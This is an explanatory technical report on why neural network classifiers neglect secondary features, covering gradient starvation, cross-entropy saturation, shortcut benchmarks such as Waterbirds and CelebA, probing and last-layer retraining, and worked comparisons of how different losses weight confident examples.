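# How loss-function tails and logit saturation suppress secondary features in neural networks

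## What it means for a network to neglect a useful feature

A neural network trained to classify pictures or texts learns patterns in the training data that predict the labels. Often any one of several patterns would be enough. Researchers call it feature neglect, or say that one feature suppresses another, when the trained network makes little use of a pattern that predicted the labels in its training data. One suspected cause is the loss function, the formula that measures the network's errors during training and so determines how much each example changes the network's parameters.

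Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) deliberately created a stark example of this neglect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They took a public collection of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog photographs and rescaled the pixel values so that every cat picture was dark (0 to 127) and every dog picture was bright (128 to 255). They then trained an image classifier similar to VGG16, a standard design at the time, without regularisation. It reached 100% accuracy on both the training pictures and test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% on the unaltered test photographs, which is worse than chance.

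The whiskers and ears were still in the training pictures. But the two pixel ranges do not overlap, so a single pixel anywhere in the image gives away the answer, and the network had no need of whiskers. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that it used brightness exclusively and never learned the animals' shapes. The first half of that seems right. The second half is more than a test score can establish, because a network may encode shape internally and still let brightness settle every prediction. (The untouched photographs also have roughly twice the contrast of the altered ones, which could cost some accuracy by itself.)

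A later dispute shows that the distinction matters. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks so that either half alone perfectly predicted the label. They found that the predictions of every network they trained depended only on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) singles out the highest-ranked components of networks trained on the same task and finds that these components generally do respond to the photograph.

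The brightness experiment also does not show the cause, since it uses only one loss function.

### Logits, cross-entropy and margins

A network that classifies inputs into two classes computes one raw score, the logit f(x), for each input x. The sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), converts the logit into a probability for one of the classes. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 3 gives 95%, and −3 gives 5%. With more classes, the network computes one logit for each, and the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, the softmax probability of one class equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other's.

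Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the loss depends on a single quantity, the margin m = y·f(x):

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

A positive margin means a correct classification, and a larger one means a more confident classification. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. It keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. (Margin also has a geometric sense, the distance from a point to the boundary between the classes. In a linear model that distance is m divided by the length of the coefficient vector.)

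### Where a feature's gradient comes from

Take a linear model, whose logit is a sum of features xⱼ, each multiplied by a coefficient wⱼ. One feature might be average brightness and another some measure of ear shape. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in the direction that lowers the total loss. By the chain rule, one step changes coefficient j by

Δwⱼ = η · Σᵢ g(mᵢ) · yᵢxᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the training examples i and η is the learning rate. The factor yᵢxᵢⱼ is the signed feature, the feature's value multiplied by the label, so that a positive number points towards the right class. The factor g(mᵢ) is the gradient weight, which is minus the slope of the loss at that example's current margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, start their analysis from the same sum. For cross-entropy the gradient weight works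 out as g(m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is just one minus the probability of the correct class.

The data determine the signed feature, while the gradient weight depends on the margin. Each example has only one margin, to which all its features contribute, so brightness and ears share the same gradient weight. Once brightness alone has made a picture's margin large, that picture also contributes little to the gradient for the ear coefficient.

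Suppose ten training pictures all have a signed brightness of 2, and two of them also have a signed ear feature of 1. With both coefficients at zero, every margin is 0 and every gradient weight is 0.5, so the total push on the ear coefficient is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, against 10 for brightness. By the time cross-entropy training in small steps has raised the brightness coefficient to 3, the ear coefficient is about 0.27. The two pictures with the ear feature now have margins of about 6.3 and gradient weights of about 0.0019, so their combined push on the ear coefficient is 0.0038, about 1/260 of what it was at the start. Suppose we then add an eleventh picture that has the ear feature and neutral brightness, a kind of picture the brightness experiment did not include. Its margin is only 0.27 and its gradient weight is 0.43, so it pushes on the ear coefficient more than 100 times as hard as the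 other two together.

In a deep network the gradient splits in much the same way. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) writes each example's gradient as the product of a Jacobian (the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters) and a residual (the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs). For softmax cross-entropy, the residual is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. As the network becomes confident in the correct answer for an example, the residual goes to zero, and so does the example's whole gradient if the Jacobian stays bounded. Unlike in the linear case, the Jacobian also changes during training, so the features change while the gradient weights shrink. Theorists often avoid this complication by studying the kernel regime, in which the output of an idealised, very wide network changes linearly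 with its parameters.

### Saturation, loss tails and separable data

An example is saturated when its margin is so large that its gradient weight is close to zero. How soon that happens depends on the loss tail, which is how the loss falls towards zero as the margin grows. Cross-entropy has an exponential tail, so at large margins each further unit of margin divides the gradient weight by about 2.7. Some other losses fall more slowly, as a power of the margin. Squared loss has no such tail because it reaches its minimum at a finite target. Its gradient also vanishes at that target, so squared loss, like cross-entropy, gives little gradient weight to examples the network has fitted.

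The tail matters most when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives every training example a positive margin. In a linear model, doubling all the coefficients of such a solution doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy, so no finite solution is best. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent then makes the coefficients grow without limit, for cross-entropy and for other smooth, decreasing losses with exponential tails. This growth widens the differences in gradient weight between examples. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the gradient weight of one with a margin of 10. If the coefficients double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margins shape the classifier, and a secondary feature that occurs mainly in easy examples receives a tiny but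 nonzero gradient from them.

### Strong features and shortcuts

In this report, a strong feature is the predictive feature that training picks up fastest, and a secondary feature is any other predictive feature that is weaker, rarer or slower to learn. Either kind can be a shortcut, which predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, or a core feature, which predicts it everywhere. In Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, a network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background of water or land. The background is therefore a shortcut, and the bird itself is the core feature.

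The stronger feature is not necessarily the more accurate one, and a feature's strength depends on more than the pictures. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, ran a milder version of the brightness experiment, in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18, a common image network, relied on colour when trained from scratch with cross-entropy. The same network relied more on the species if it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs. The pictures and the loss were the same in both cases, so the starting parameters determined which feature was strong.

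The training set does not always contain enough information to tell a shortcut from a core feature. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) varies the share of dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats in steps of ten percentage points. At both ends of the range, fur colour and species coincide in every picture, so no method can determine from the labels which of the two is the intended target. A different loss could at best lead the network to use both features.

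### Two explanations for neglect

The first explanation is that saturation causes neglect. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues argue in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) that when a network learns one feature faster than the rest, the examples containing that feature soon stop contributing gradient, so the network never gets enough signal to learn the other features. The term "gradient starvation" goes back to the 2018 brightness paper, which also proves a version of the claim for a heavily simplified network.

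Their simplest illustration uses two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network trained with cross-entropy learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separated them almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large logits did. This result fits the saturation account but doesn't establish saturation as the cause, because a logit penalty also changes the optimal solution.

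Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also blame cross-entropy, but they focus on the solution that training approaches. On separable data, this is the max-margin solution, the smallest-norm classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1. They show that this classifier can depend more on a shortcut than on a core feature, even when the core feature alone would classify every training example correctly.

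The other explanation is that gradient descent favours strong features whatever the loss. It rests largely on work with squared loss. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that the time a deep linear network takes to learn an input-output relationship is inversely proportional to that relationship's strength. In the kernel regime, according to Lim and colleagues, the error along each independent direction of the data shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where t is training time and λ measures the direction's strength. If one direction has a λ of 100 and another a λ of 1, the second still has about 95% of its error when the first has lost 99%. If training stops there, the network appears to neglect the weaker direction, even though the stronger one did nothing to slow it.

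I think the crux is what would happen to the secondary feature if the strong one were absent.

If the saturation account is right, the network would learn the feature much faster, because the examples would stay unsaturated. It would learn the feature at the same pace as before under the strength account in its purest form.

There is some evidence that saturation is not the only reason networks neglect useful features. Lim and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the digits' colour matched the label in 95% of the training images but was uninformative at test time. Test accuracy was about 92% with cross-entropy, with a penalty on the logits, and with squared loss, compared with more than 98% for ordinary digits. They concluded that the pull towards max-margin solutions is "not the only" major cause. However, similar scores on one easy task cannot rule out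 a larger role for the loss elsewhere.

Other results suggest that both explanations are incomplete. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), plain gradient descent on squared loss learns the components of the data one by one, from strongest to weakest, but a variant called spectral gradient descent learns them simultaneously, so the ordering depends on the optimiser. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifts a network's preference between the digit half and the photograph half of joined images by changing the activation function, the nonlinearity inside each unit, although with enough training the network still relied mainly on the simple features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites findings that optimisers that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because such solutions occupy far more of the space of possible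 parameters. If so, some neglect would remain whichever loss was used.

### When neglect does harm

Neglecting a useful feature does little harm, and may even help, if the strong feature still predicts the label where the network will be used. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that concentrating on frequent features keeps a network from fitting the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise conjecture that starvation protects against overfitting when training and test data come from the same source. On ordinary cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network was about as accurate with plain cross-entropy (95.2%) as with the logit penalty meant to prevent starvation (95.3%).

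Neglecting a useful feature does harm when the strong feature fails. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network can fit the whole book by learning the arrows. In their view, the problem is that the network never learns chess, which it will need for any board without an arrow. They don't object to its learning the arrows as well.

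Their experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and hair colour correlated with gender in the training data, where blond men made up 1,387 of some 162,000 pictures, or 0.85%. A network trained with plain cross-entropy reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on blond men. The second figure is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, where each group combines a label with a shortcut value. If blond men are about as rare in the test set, the errors on them lower the average by only half a percentage point, so someone who looks only at average accuracy would almost certainly not notice them.

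## How to tell whether a feature is missing or only unused

If a network classifies only 40.4% of blond men correctly, hair colour may be missing from its hidden layers, or it may be present but unused because the last layer, which turns hidden activations into logits, gives more weight to gender. An unused feature is much easier to repair. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, so diagnosing the problem requires examining the hidden layers and then the training run.

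### Examples on which the features disagree

The first measurement is accuracy on examples where the strong and secondary features point to different classes. Such examples can be scarce. The Waterbirds training set has 184 and 56 pictures in the two groups where bird and background conflict, compared with 3,498 and 1,057 in the two groups where they match. The test set therefore needs deliberate balancing. If the data contain no conflicting examples, someone has to make them, for instance by pasting birds onto the wrong backgrounds.

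Reporting results for every group, as well as the worst one, helps show whether a network uses a feature. Lim and colleagues list the share of test pictures that a ResNet-18 labelled as waterbirds: 92.7% of waterbirds on water, 47.2% of waterbirds on land, 24.0% of landbirds on water and 0.6% of landbirds on land. The bird influenced the label more than the background did. Going from landbirds to waterbirds raises the share by 47 points on land and 69 on water, while going from land to water raises it by only 23 points for landbirds and 45 for waterbirds. The network still mislabelled more than half of the waterbirds on land, and the worst-group accuracy of 47.2% could, on its own, wrongly suggest that it ignored the bird.

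The secondary feature can affect the logit even when accuracy on conflicting examples is 0%. Suppose the strong feature contributes 5 to the logit and the secondary feature 3. When they conflict, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, so the network is always wrong, although the secondary feature alone would give the right answer with 95% confidence. Real networks can add up features in nearly this way. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a Waterbirds network's logit for a picture was roughly the logit for the bird alone plus the logit for the background alone.

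### Each feature on its own

The next step is to present the features separately. *Gradient Starvation* does this with Colored MNIST, a noisier version of the coloured-digit task described earlier. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the trained networks on four kinds of image:

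- grey digits, which carry only shape
- coloured digits, which carry both features, usually in conflict
- blank coloured images, which carry only colour
- blank grey images, which carry neither and so reveal the network's default answer

A network that always follows colour should get about 10% of the blank coloured images right. The network trained with plain cross-entropy got 9.4%, and so did the one trained with a penalty on large logits. A third network, trained with invariant risk minimisation (which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across the two training sets), got 49.6%, which is chance level. So the logit penalty did not stop the network from learning colour.

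The two networks differed in confidence. The entropy of the predicted probabilities is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 nats for an even split between two classes. On the blank coloured images, it was 0.00 for the network trained with cross-entropy and 0.41 for the one trained with the penalty. If these values are in nats, 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, or a logit of 1.8 in favour of the colour's class, while an entropy that rounds to 0.00 requires a logit above 7. If the contributions of colour and shape roughly add, the digit's shape has to outweigh a logit of 1.8 in the penalised network and more than 7 in the cross-entropy network. On coloured digits, the penalised network scored 67.2% and the cross-entropy network 23.9%.

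The 23.9% is still well above 9.4%, so the presence of a digit changed some of the cross-entropy network's answers. This may be a weak effect of shape. It may also be noise, because the network must have memorised some of the wrong labels to reach 91.1% training accuracy when colour and shape together allow only about 85%.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it was 94.7%, 93.7% and 94.0%. Without the backgrounds, the network trained only on matching pictures classified birds about as well as the others.

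But the blank itself may influence the network's answer. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that if half of an image normally shows a 0 or a 1, an empty half looks more like a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

Swapping avoids this problem. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace one part of an image with the same part of another image and measure the total absolute change in the network's output. If E_core is the change from swapping the core part and E_spu the change from swapping the shortcut, their measure is the average over images of

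E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

A value of 100% means that only the core feature affects the output, and 0% means that only the shortcut does. Chew and Wang joined handwritten digits to small photographs, with the photograph as the core feature. A network trained with uninformative digits scored 95.6%, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. When the digits correlated with the label, the score fell to 69.9%. The score measures use, so a feature that the last layer ignores would score close to zero however well the hidden layers represent it.

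### Probing and retraining the last layer

Researchers look for an unused feature by freezing the network, collecting its hidden activations and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from them. The feature must be uncorrelated with the strong feature in the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe can succeed by detecting the strong feature instead. If the probe does well on new examples, the feature is decodable from the activations.

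A probe that predicts the class label from the activations just before the logits can replace the original last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. They discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where a network must judge how two sentences relate and negation words are the shortcut, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

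Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then applied the same procedure to networks trained with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After retraining, it was 90.0% and 91.1%, so the advantage of group DRO had come almost entirely from a better last layer. Similarly, training without weight decay on CelebA gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

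These results count against the idea that networks usually fail to learn the secondary feature. They need a control, though, because a feature may be decodable for reasons that have nothing to do with the training run. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three starting points, all with a ResNet-50:

| Network | Waterbirds, before retraining | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before retraining | CelebA, after |
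|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the task | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the task from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Most of what the probe finds on Waterbirds was learned in pretraining. With a larger pretrained network, Izmailov and colleagues got 94.0% without training it on Waterbirds and 94.3% with, and they advise against using the dataset as a main measure of feature learning. A network trained from scratch on the roughly 4,800 Waterbirds images reaches only 53.9% even with a new last layer, so the bird feature is largely missing. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training learns the secondary feature, since a network trained from scratch on it reaches 85.0%.

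Results are more mixed for networks trained from scratch on joined images. Consistent with Shah and colleagues' earlier results, Kirichenko and colleagues found 0% worst-group accuracy when the top half, a 0 or a 1, perfectly predicted the label. As a control, they trained other networks on the top half alone and then fitted a new last layer to the joined images. With a second pair of digits in the bottom half, the control decoded them with 92.5% accuracy and the network trained on both halves with about 99%, so that network had learned something about the bottom half. With cars and trucks, the control reached 61.4% and the network trained on both halves did no better. With clothing, the control reached 92.1%, about the same as the network trained on both halves, so a high score there is little evidence that a network learned about the bottom half in training. When the top half matched the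 label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the networks trained on both halves beat the control on every dataset.

A feature can also be partly missing. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which colour always matched the label, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. Most of the shortfall was in the last layer. The remaining 17 points may reflect a poorer representation, although the new last layer also had much less data to learn from.

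Later work has questioned whether retraining the last layer is enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. Chew and Wang offer an explanation for image networks. In their joined images, retraining raised the core feature's share of the effect on the output from 69.9% to only 81.6%. The same channel responded to the digit at some image locations and to the photograph at others, and the network mixed the two by averaging over all locations before the last layer. When Chew and Wang also replaced the averaging step with a trainable weighting of locations, the share rose to 95.2%. A probe that fails to find a feature after the averaging step should therefore be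 repeated before that step.

If the secondary feature is decodable but unused, the problem is in the last layer, and retraining that layer is the obvious thing to try before changing the loss. If the feature is not decodable at any layer, the problem is in the representation, and a new last layer can't fix it. Neither result shows whether saturation is the cause. The last layer is a linear model trained with the same gradient weights, so early saturation could leave a well-represented feature with a small coefficient, as it did with the ear feature in the worked example above. A missing feature could equally result from too little data, as it probably does in networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds.

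### Gradient weights during training

Saturation is easy to log because, under cross-entropy, the predicted probabilities already give each example's gradient weight. *Gradient Starvation* tracks this weight as α for each training example in its theory. The mean gradient weight and mean loss are useful when computed separately for examples on which the strong and secondary features agree and examples on which they conflict.

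A group's share of the gradient weight depends on its size as well as its mean. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training examples agree and have a mean gradient weight of 0.001, while the other 50 conflict and have a mean of 0.2. The totals are 0.95 and 10, so the conflicting examples supply about 91% of the gradient weight. The secondary feature can still receive a substantial gradient from them, even though the agreeing examples are saturated. In a dataset without conflicting examples, the same saturation would leave almost no gradient for any feature.

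The log is most informative next to a probe run at several checkpoints:

- If the probe's accuracy stops rising when the agreeing examples saturate, that fits the saturation account, though the timing could be a coincidence.
- If it stalls while both groups still have large gradient weights, saturation is a poor explanation.
- If the gradient weight falls to nearly zero in both groups but accuracy on conflicting test examples stays low, the network has probably memorised the conflicting training examples.

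Loss and gradient weight are almost equal for confidently correct examples, at about 0.0067 each for a margin of 5, but they differ on mistakes. At a margin of −5, the loss is 5.0, while the gradient weight is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. A rising mean loss with a steady mean gradient weight therefore suggests that a few examples are becoming badly wrong. With a finite-target loss, the gradient weight turns negative once the margin passes the target, so the average should use absolute values to keep positive and negative weights from cancelling.

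### Availability

Lim and colleagues propose a measure of how easily a network can learn a given feature, which they call availability. Let g be a list with one entry per example, +1 or −1 according to the class the feature points to. Let K be the matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the output's gradients at those examples, taken with respect to the parameters. A large positive entry means that a training step on one example also moves the output for the other in the same direction. Availability is

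A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The value is high when examples that share the feature move together during training.

Suppose four examples have a strong feature s = (1, 1, −1, −1) and a secondary feature c = (1, −1, 1, −1), and let K = ssᵀ + ccᵀ/4. The eigenvalues of K are 4 along s and 1 along c, and ‖K‖_F = √17. The availability of s is therefore 4/√17 ≈ 0.97, and that of c is 1/√17 ≈ 0.24. In the kernel regime with squared loss, the error along s would shrink four times as fast as the error along c.

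Lim and colleagues pair availability with predictability, the average of the label times g. A feature that agrees with the label in 95% of examples scores 0.90 by that formula, but they list 0.95 for such cases, which is the agreement rate. They estimated K from 500 training images at a time. After 1,000 updates on their own version of Colored MNIST, the availability of the shortcut exceeded that of the true label by 0.098 with cross-entropy, 0.083 with squared loss and 0.073 with a logit penalty. On Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the gap was 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.045 over five runs, which is too noisy to mean much. For the real photographs, they chose the "shortcut label" using the network's predictions, so it wasn't simply the background or the person's gender.

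The researchers acknowledge that availability can miss a shortcut that a network learns after a stronger one. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The network first classified every picture as a landbird, because 78% of them were, and only later came to rely on the background. The background's availability stayed below that of the true label throughout, even though the network's eventual predictions followed the background more closely. Availability also doesn't show whether a feature is decodable or used at the end of training, so it can't replace the earlier tests.

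### How tuning can mislead

All of these measurements depend on the training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues raised weight decay tenfold on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1% with the loss unchanged. After last-layer retraining, the accuracies were 92.9% and 88.0%, a gap of only 4.9 points. Someone who had also changed the loss could easily have attributed the fifty-point drop to the loss.

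Tuning on validation data with group labels can make a method appear to help. In the Colored MNIST comparison, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test environment, where ignoring colour improves accuracy, and they present the results only as a probe of which features a network learns. Their penalised network reached 70.0% training accuracy, below the roughly 85% achievable from colour alone, so with the chosen settings it used colour less than the training labels justified. For CelebA, they tuned four settings, a penalty strength and a target logit for each of the two classes, to maximise worst-group accuracy. Separate targets can shift the decision boundary so that the network predicts "blond" more often, which would help blond men even if the network's features stayed the same.

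Selecting the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy can also hide a network's neglect of a feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that in most group DRO runs, the checkpoint selected this way did well on the worst group, but the final network did poorly. If an experimenter compares two losses using checkpoints selected this way, both checkpoints may come from before the losses would have produced different results.

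A fair comparison gives each loss the same number of tuning trials and reports two results for each, one with settings chosen for average accuracy and one with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy. The final test set should not be used to choose either group of settings. The comparison should also include last-layer retraining with the same group labels, because a new loss that needs those labels for tuning has to beat using them to fit one linear layer.

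## How much gradient each loss gives to a confident example

We can compare losses by how much gradient they give to an example that the network already classifies confidently. Here we differentiate eight losses to find their gradient weights g(m). The logistic loss is the same as two-class cross-entropy.

| Loss | Formula | g(m) | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−m) | exp(−m) | 1 | 0.135 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
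| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 up to m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − m)²/2 | 1 − m | 1 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Power tail | 1/(1 + m) | 1/(1 + m)² | 1 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.0083 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 0.95·log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.05·log(1 + exp(m)) | 0.95 − σ(m) | 0.45 | 0.069 | −0.043 | −0.050 |
| Logit penalty, 0.1 | log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.05m² | 1/(1 + exp(m)) − 0.1m | 0.5 | −0.081 | −0.493 | −1.000 |
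| Temperature 4 | log(1 + exp(−m/4)) | 1/(4 + 4·exp(m/4)) | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The power-tail formulas apply only to nonnegative margins. Label smoothing of 0.1 spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over both classes, so the target for the correct class is 0.95 instead of 1. The logit penalty adds a multiple of the squared logit to the logistic loss. A temperature of 4 divides the logit by 4 before the sigmoid.

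Under the exponential, logistic, power-tail and temperature losses, the gradient weight shrinks but stays positive, so each example always pushes its own margin up slightly. The hinge weight is zero beyond a margin of 1. The squared, smoothed and penalised losses have finite target margins of 1, 2.94 and 1.63, beyond which the weight is negative. An example past its target pushes down the coefficient of every feature that points to its correct class, including the secondary feature. The size of this negative weight is 9 at a margin of 10 under squared loss, but never exceeds 0.05 at any margin under label smoothing.

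Multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect in gradient descent as changing the learning rate, so the ratios within a row matter more than the absolute sizes. An example at a margin of 0 gets 75 times as much gradient as one at a margin of 5 under the logistic loss, 36 times as much under the power tail and 2.2 times as much at temperature 4. The loss at temperature 4 still has an exponential tail, though, and reaches any given degree of saturation at four times the margin that the logistic loss does.

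The exponential and logistic losses are nearly identical at large positive margins but differ greatly at negative ones. At a margin of −5, the exponential weight is 148 and the logistic weight is 0.99, so one mislabelled example can dominate training under the exponential loss but not under the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the same classifier under both losses when the data are separable, because every margin eventually becomes positive and only the tail of the loss then matters.

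### More than two classes

The logistic formula carries over to softmax with a suitable definition of the margin. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, compare the correct class's logit z_y with all the other logits combined:

m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_k), with the sum over the wrong classes k

The loss is again log(1 + exp(−m)), and the gradient weight on the correct logit is again 1/(1 + exp(m)). Each wrong logit receives a downward push equal to its predicted probability, so the largest wrong logits receive most of the push. The downward pushes add up to the upward push on the correct logit.

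The more classes a task has, the larger the correct logit's lead must be before an example saturates. Suppose the correct logit is 5 higher than every other logit. With two classes, the gradient weight is 0.0067. With ten classes, the nine other logits together reduce the margin to 2.8, and the weight is 0.057. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the margin is −1.9 and the weight is 0.87, even though the network ranks the correct class first.

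### How margins grow during training

A smaller gradient weight also means a slower rise in the margin. Take a linear model and a single example whose signed feature is 1. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the margin grows at the rate dm/dt = g(m), which has an exact solution for each of four losses:

- Logistic: m + exp(m) = 1 + t, so m is roughly log t once t is large
- Power tail: m = (1 + 3t)^(1/3) − 1
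- Squared: m = 1 − exp(−t)
- Hinge: m = t until the margin reaches 1, where it stops

| Time t | Logistic | Power tail | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 30.1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Under the logistic loss, each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds only about 2.3 to the margin. Soudry and colleagues prove that the coefficients of a linear classifier also grow logarithmically on any separable dataset, while the training loss falls in inverse proportion to training time. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) extends the result to constant step sizes so large that the loss does not fall steadily.

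Soudry and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger logits increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. A rising validation loss is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is getting worse.

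Depth changes how the margin grows early in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer under strong simplifying assumptions, including that each class consists of one repeated input. With hinge loss, the margin grows exponentially because the two layers amplify each other, then stops at 1. With cross-entropy, learning also starts slowly and accelerates, but the margin eventually grows no faster than the logarithm of training time.

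The optimiser can undo much of the late slowdown. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that larger steps can compensate for the vanishing gradients of the exponential loss. The gap to the limiting classifier then shrinks as log(t)/√t instead of 1/log(t). The Adam optimiser makes a similar correction by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. If all the gradients shrink together, Adam's steps barely shrink until the gradients approach ε, a small constant in the denominator. Barron and colleagues calculate that with weight decay the margin should settle near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In their experiments it settled at 17.9.

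Adam does not restore the balance between examples. It rescales each parameter's gradient after the contributions of all the examples have been summed, so an example with 75 times the gradient weight of another still has 75 times the weight after rescaling.

### When every example is alike

A simple control calculation separates the effect of the loss from the effect of feature strength. Suppose every training example has a signed strong feature of 3 and a signed secondary feature of 1. All the examples then have the same margin and the same gradient weight, so each step of gradient descent changes the two coefficients by

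(Δw₁, Δw₂) = η · N · g(m) · (3, 1)

where N is the number of examples. The loss enters only through g(m), which multiplies both changes. Starting from zero, the coefficients therefore stay in the ratio 3:1 throughout training. The strong feature contributes 3 × 3 = 9 parts of the logit and the secondary feature 1 × 1 = 1 part, a split of 90% to 10%.

The two features contribute to the logit in the same proportion under every loss in the table. Squared loss ends with coefficients of 0.3 on the strong feature and 0.1 on the secondary one, and label smoothing ends with about 0.88 and 0.29. Under cross-entropy, the coefficients keep growing in the same ratio. The secondary feature predicts every label perfectly, yet it contributes only a tenth of the logit, even under a loss that never saturates. If the strong feature pointed to the wrong class at test time, all these classifiers would be wrong.

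In a linear model trained from zero by gradient descent, the choice of loss can change the balance between features only if the examples differ. When they do, the loss determines how much weight small-margin examples get relative to large-margin ones. Fast saturation hurts a secondary feature that occurs mainly in easy examples, but it can help one that occurs mainly in hard examples.

Changing the optimiser can alter the split even when the examples are identical. Adam removes the threefold difference between the two gradients (if ε is negligible), so both coefficients grow equally and the logit splits 75% to 25%, again under every loss.

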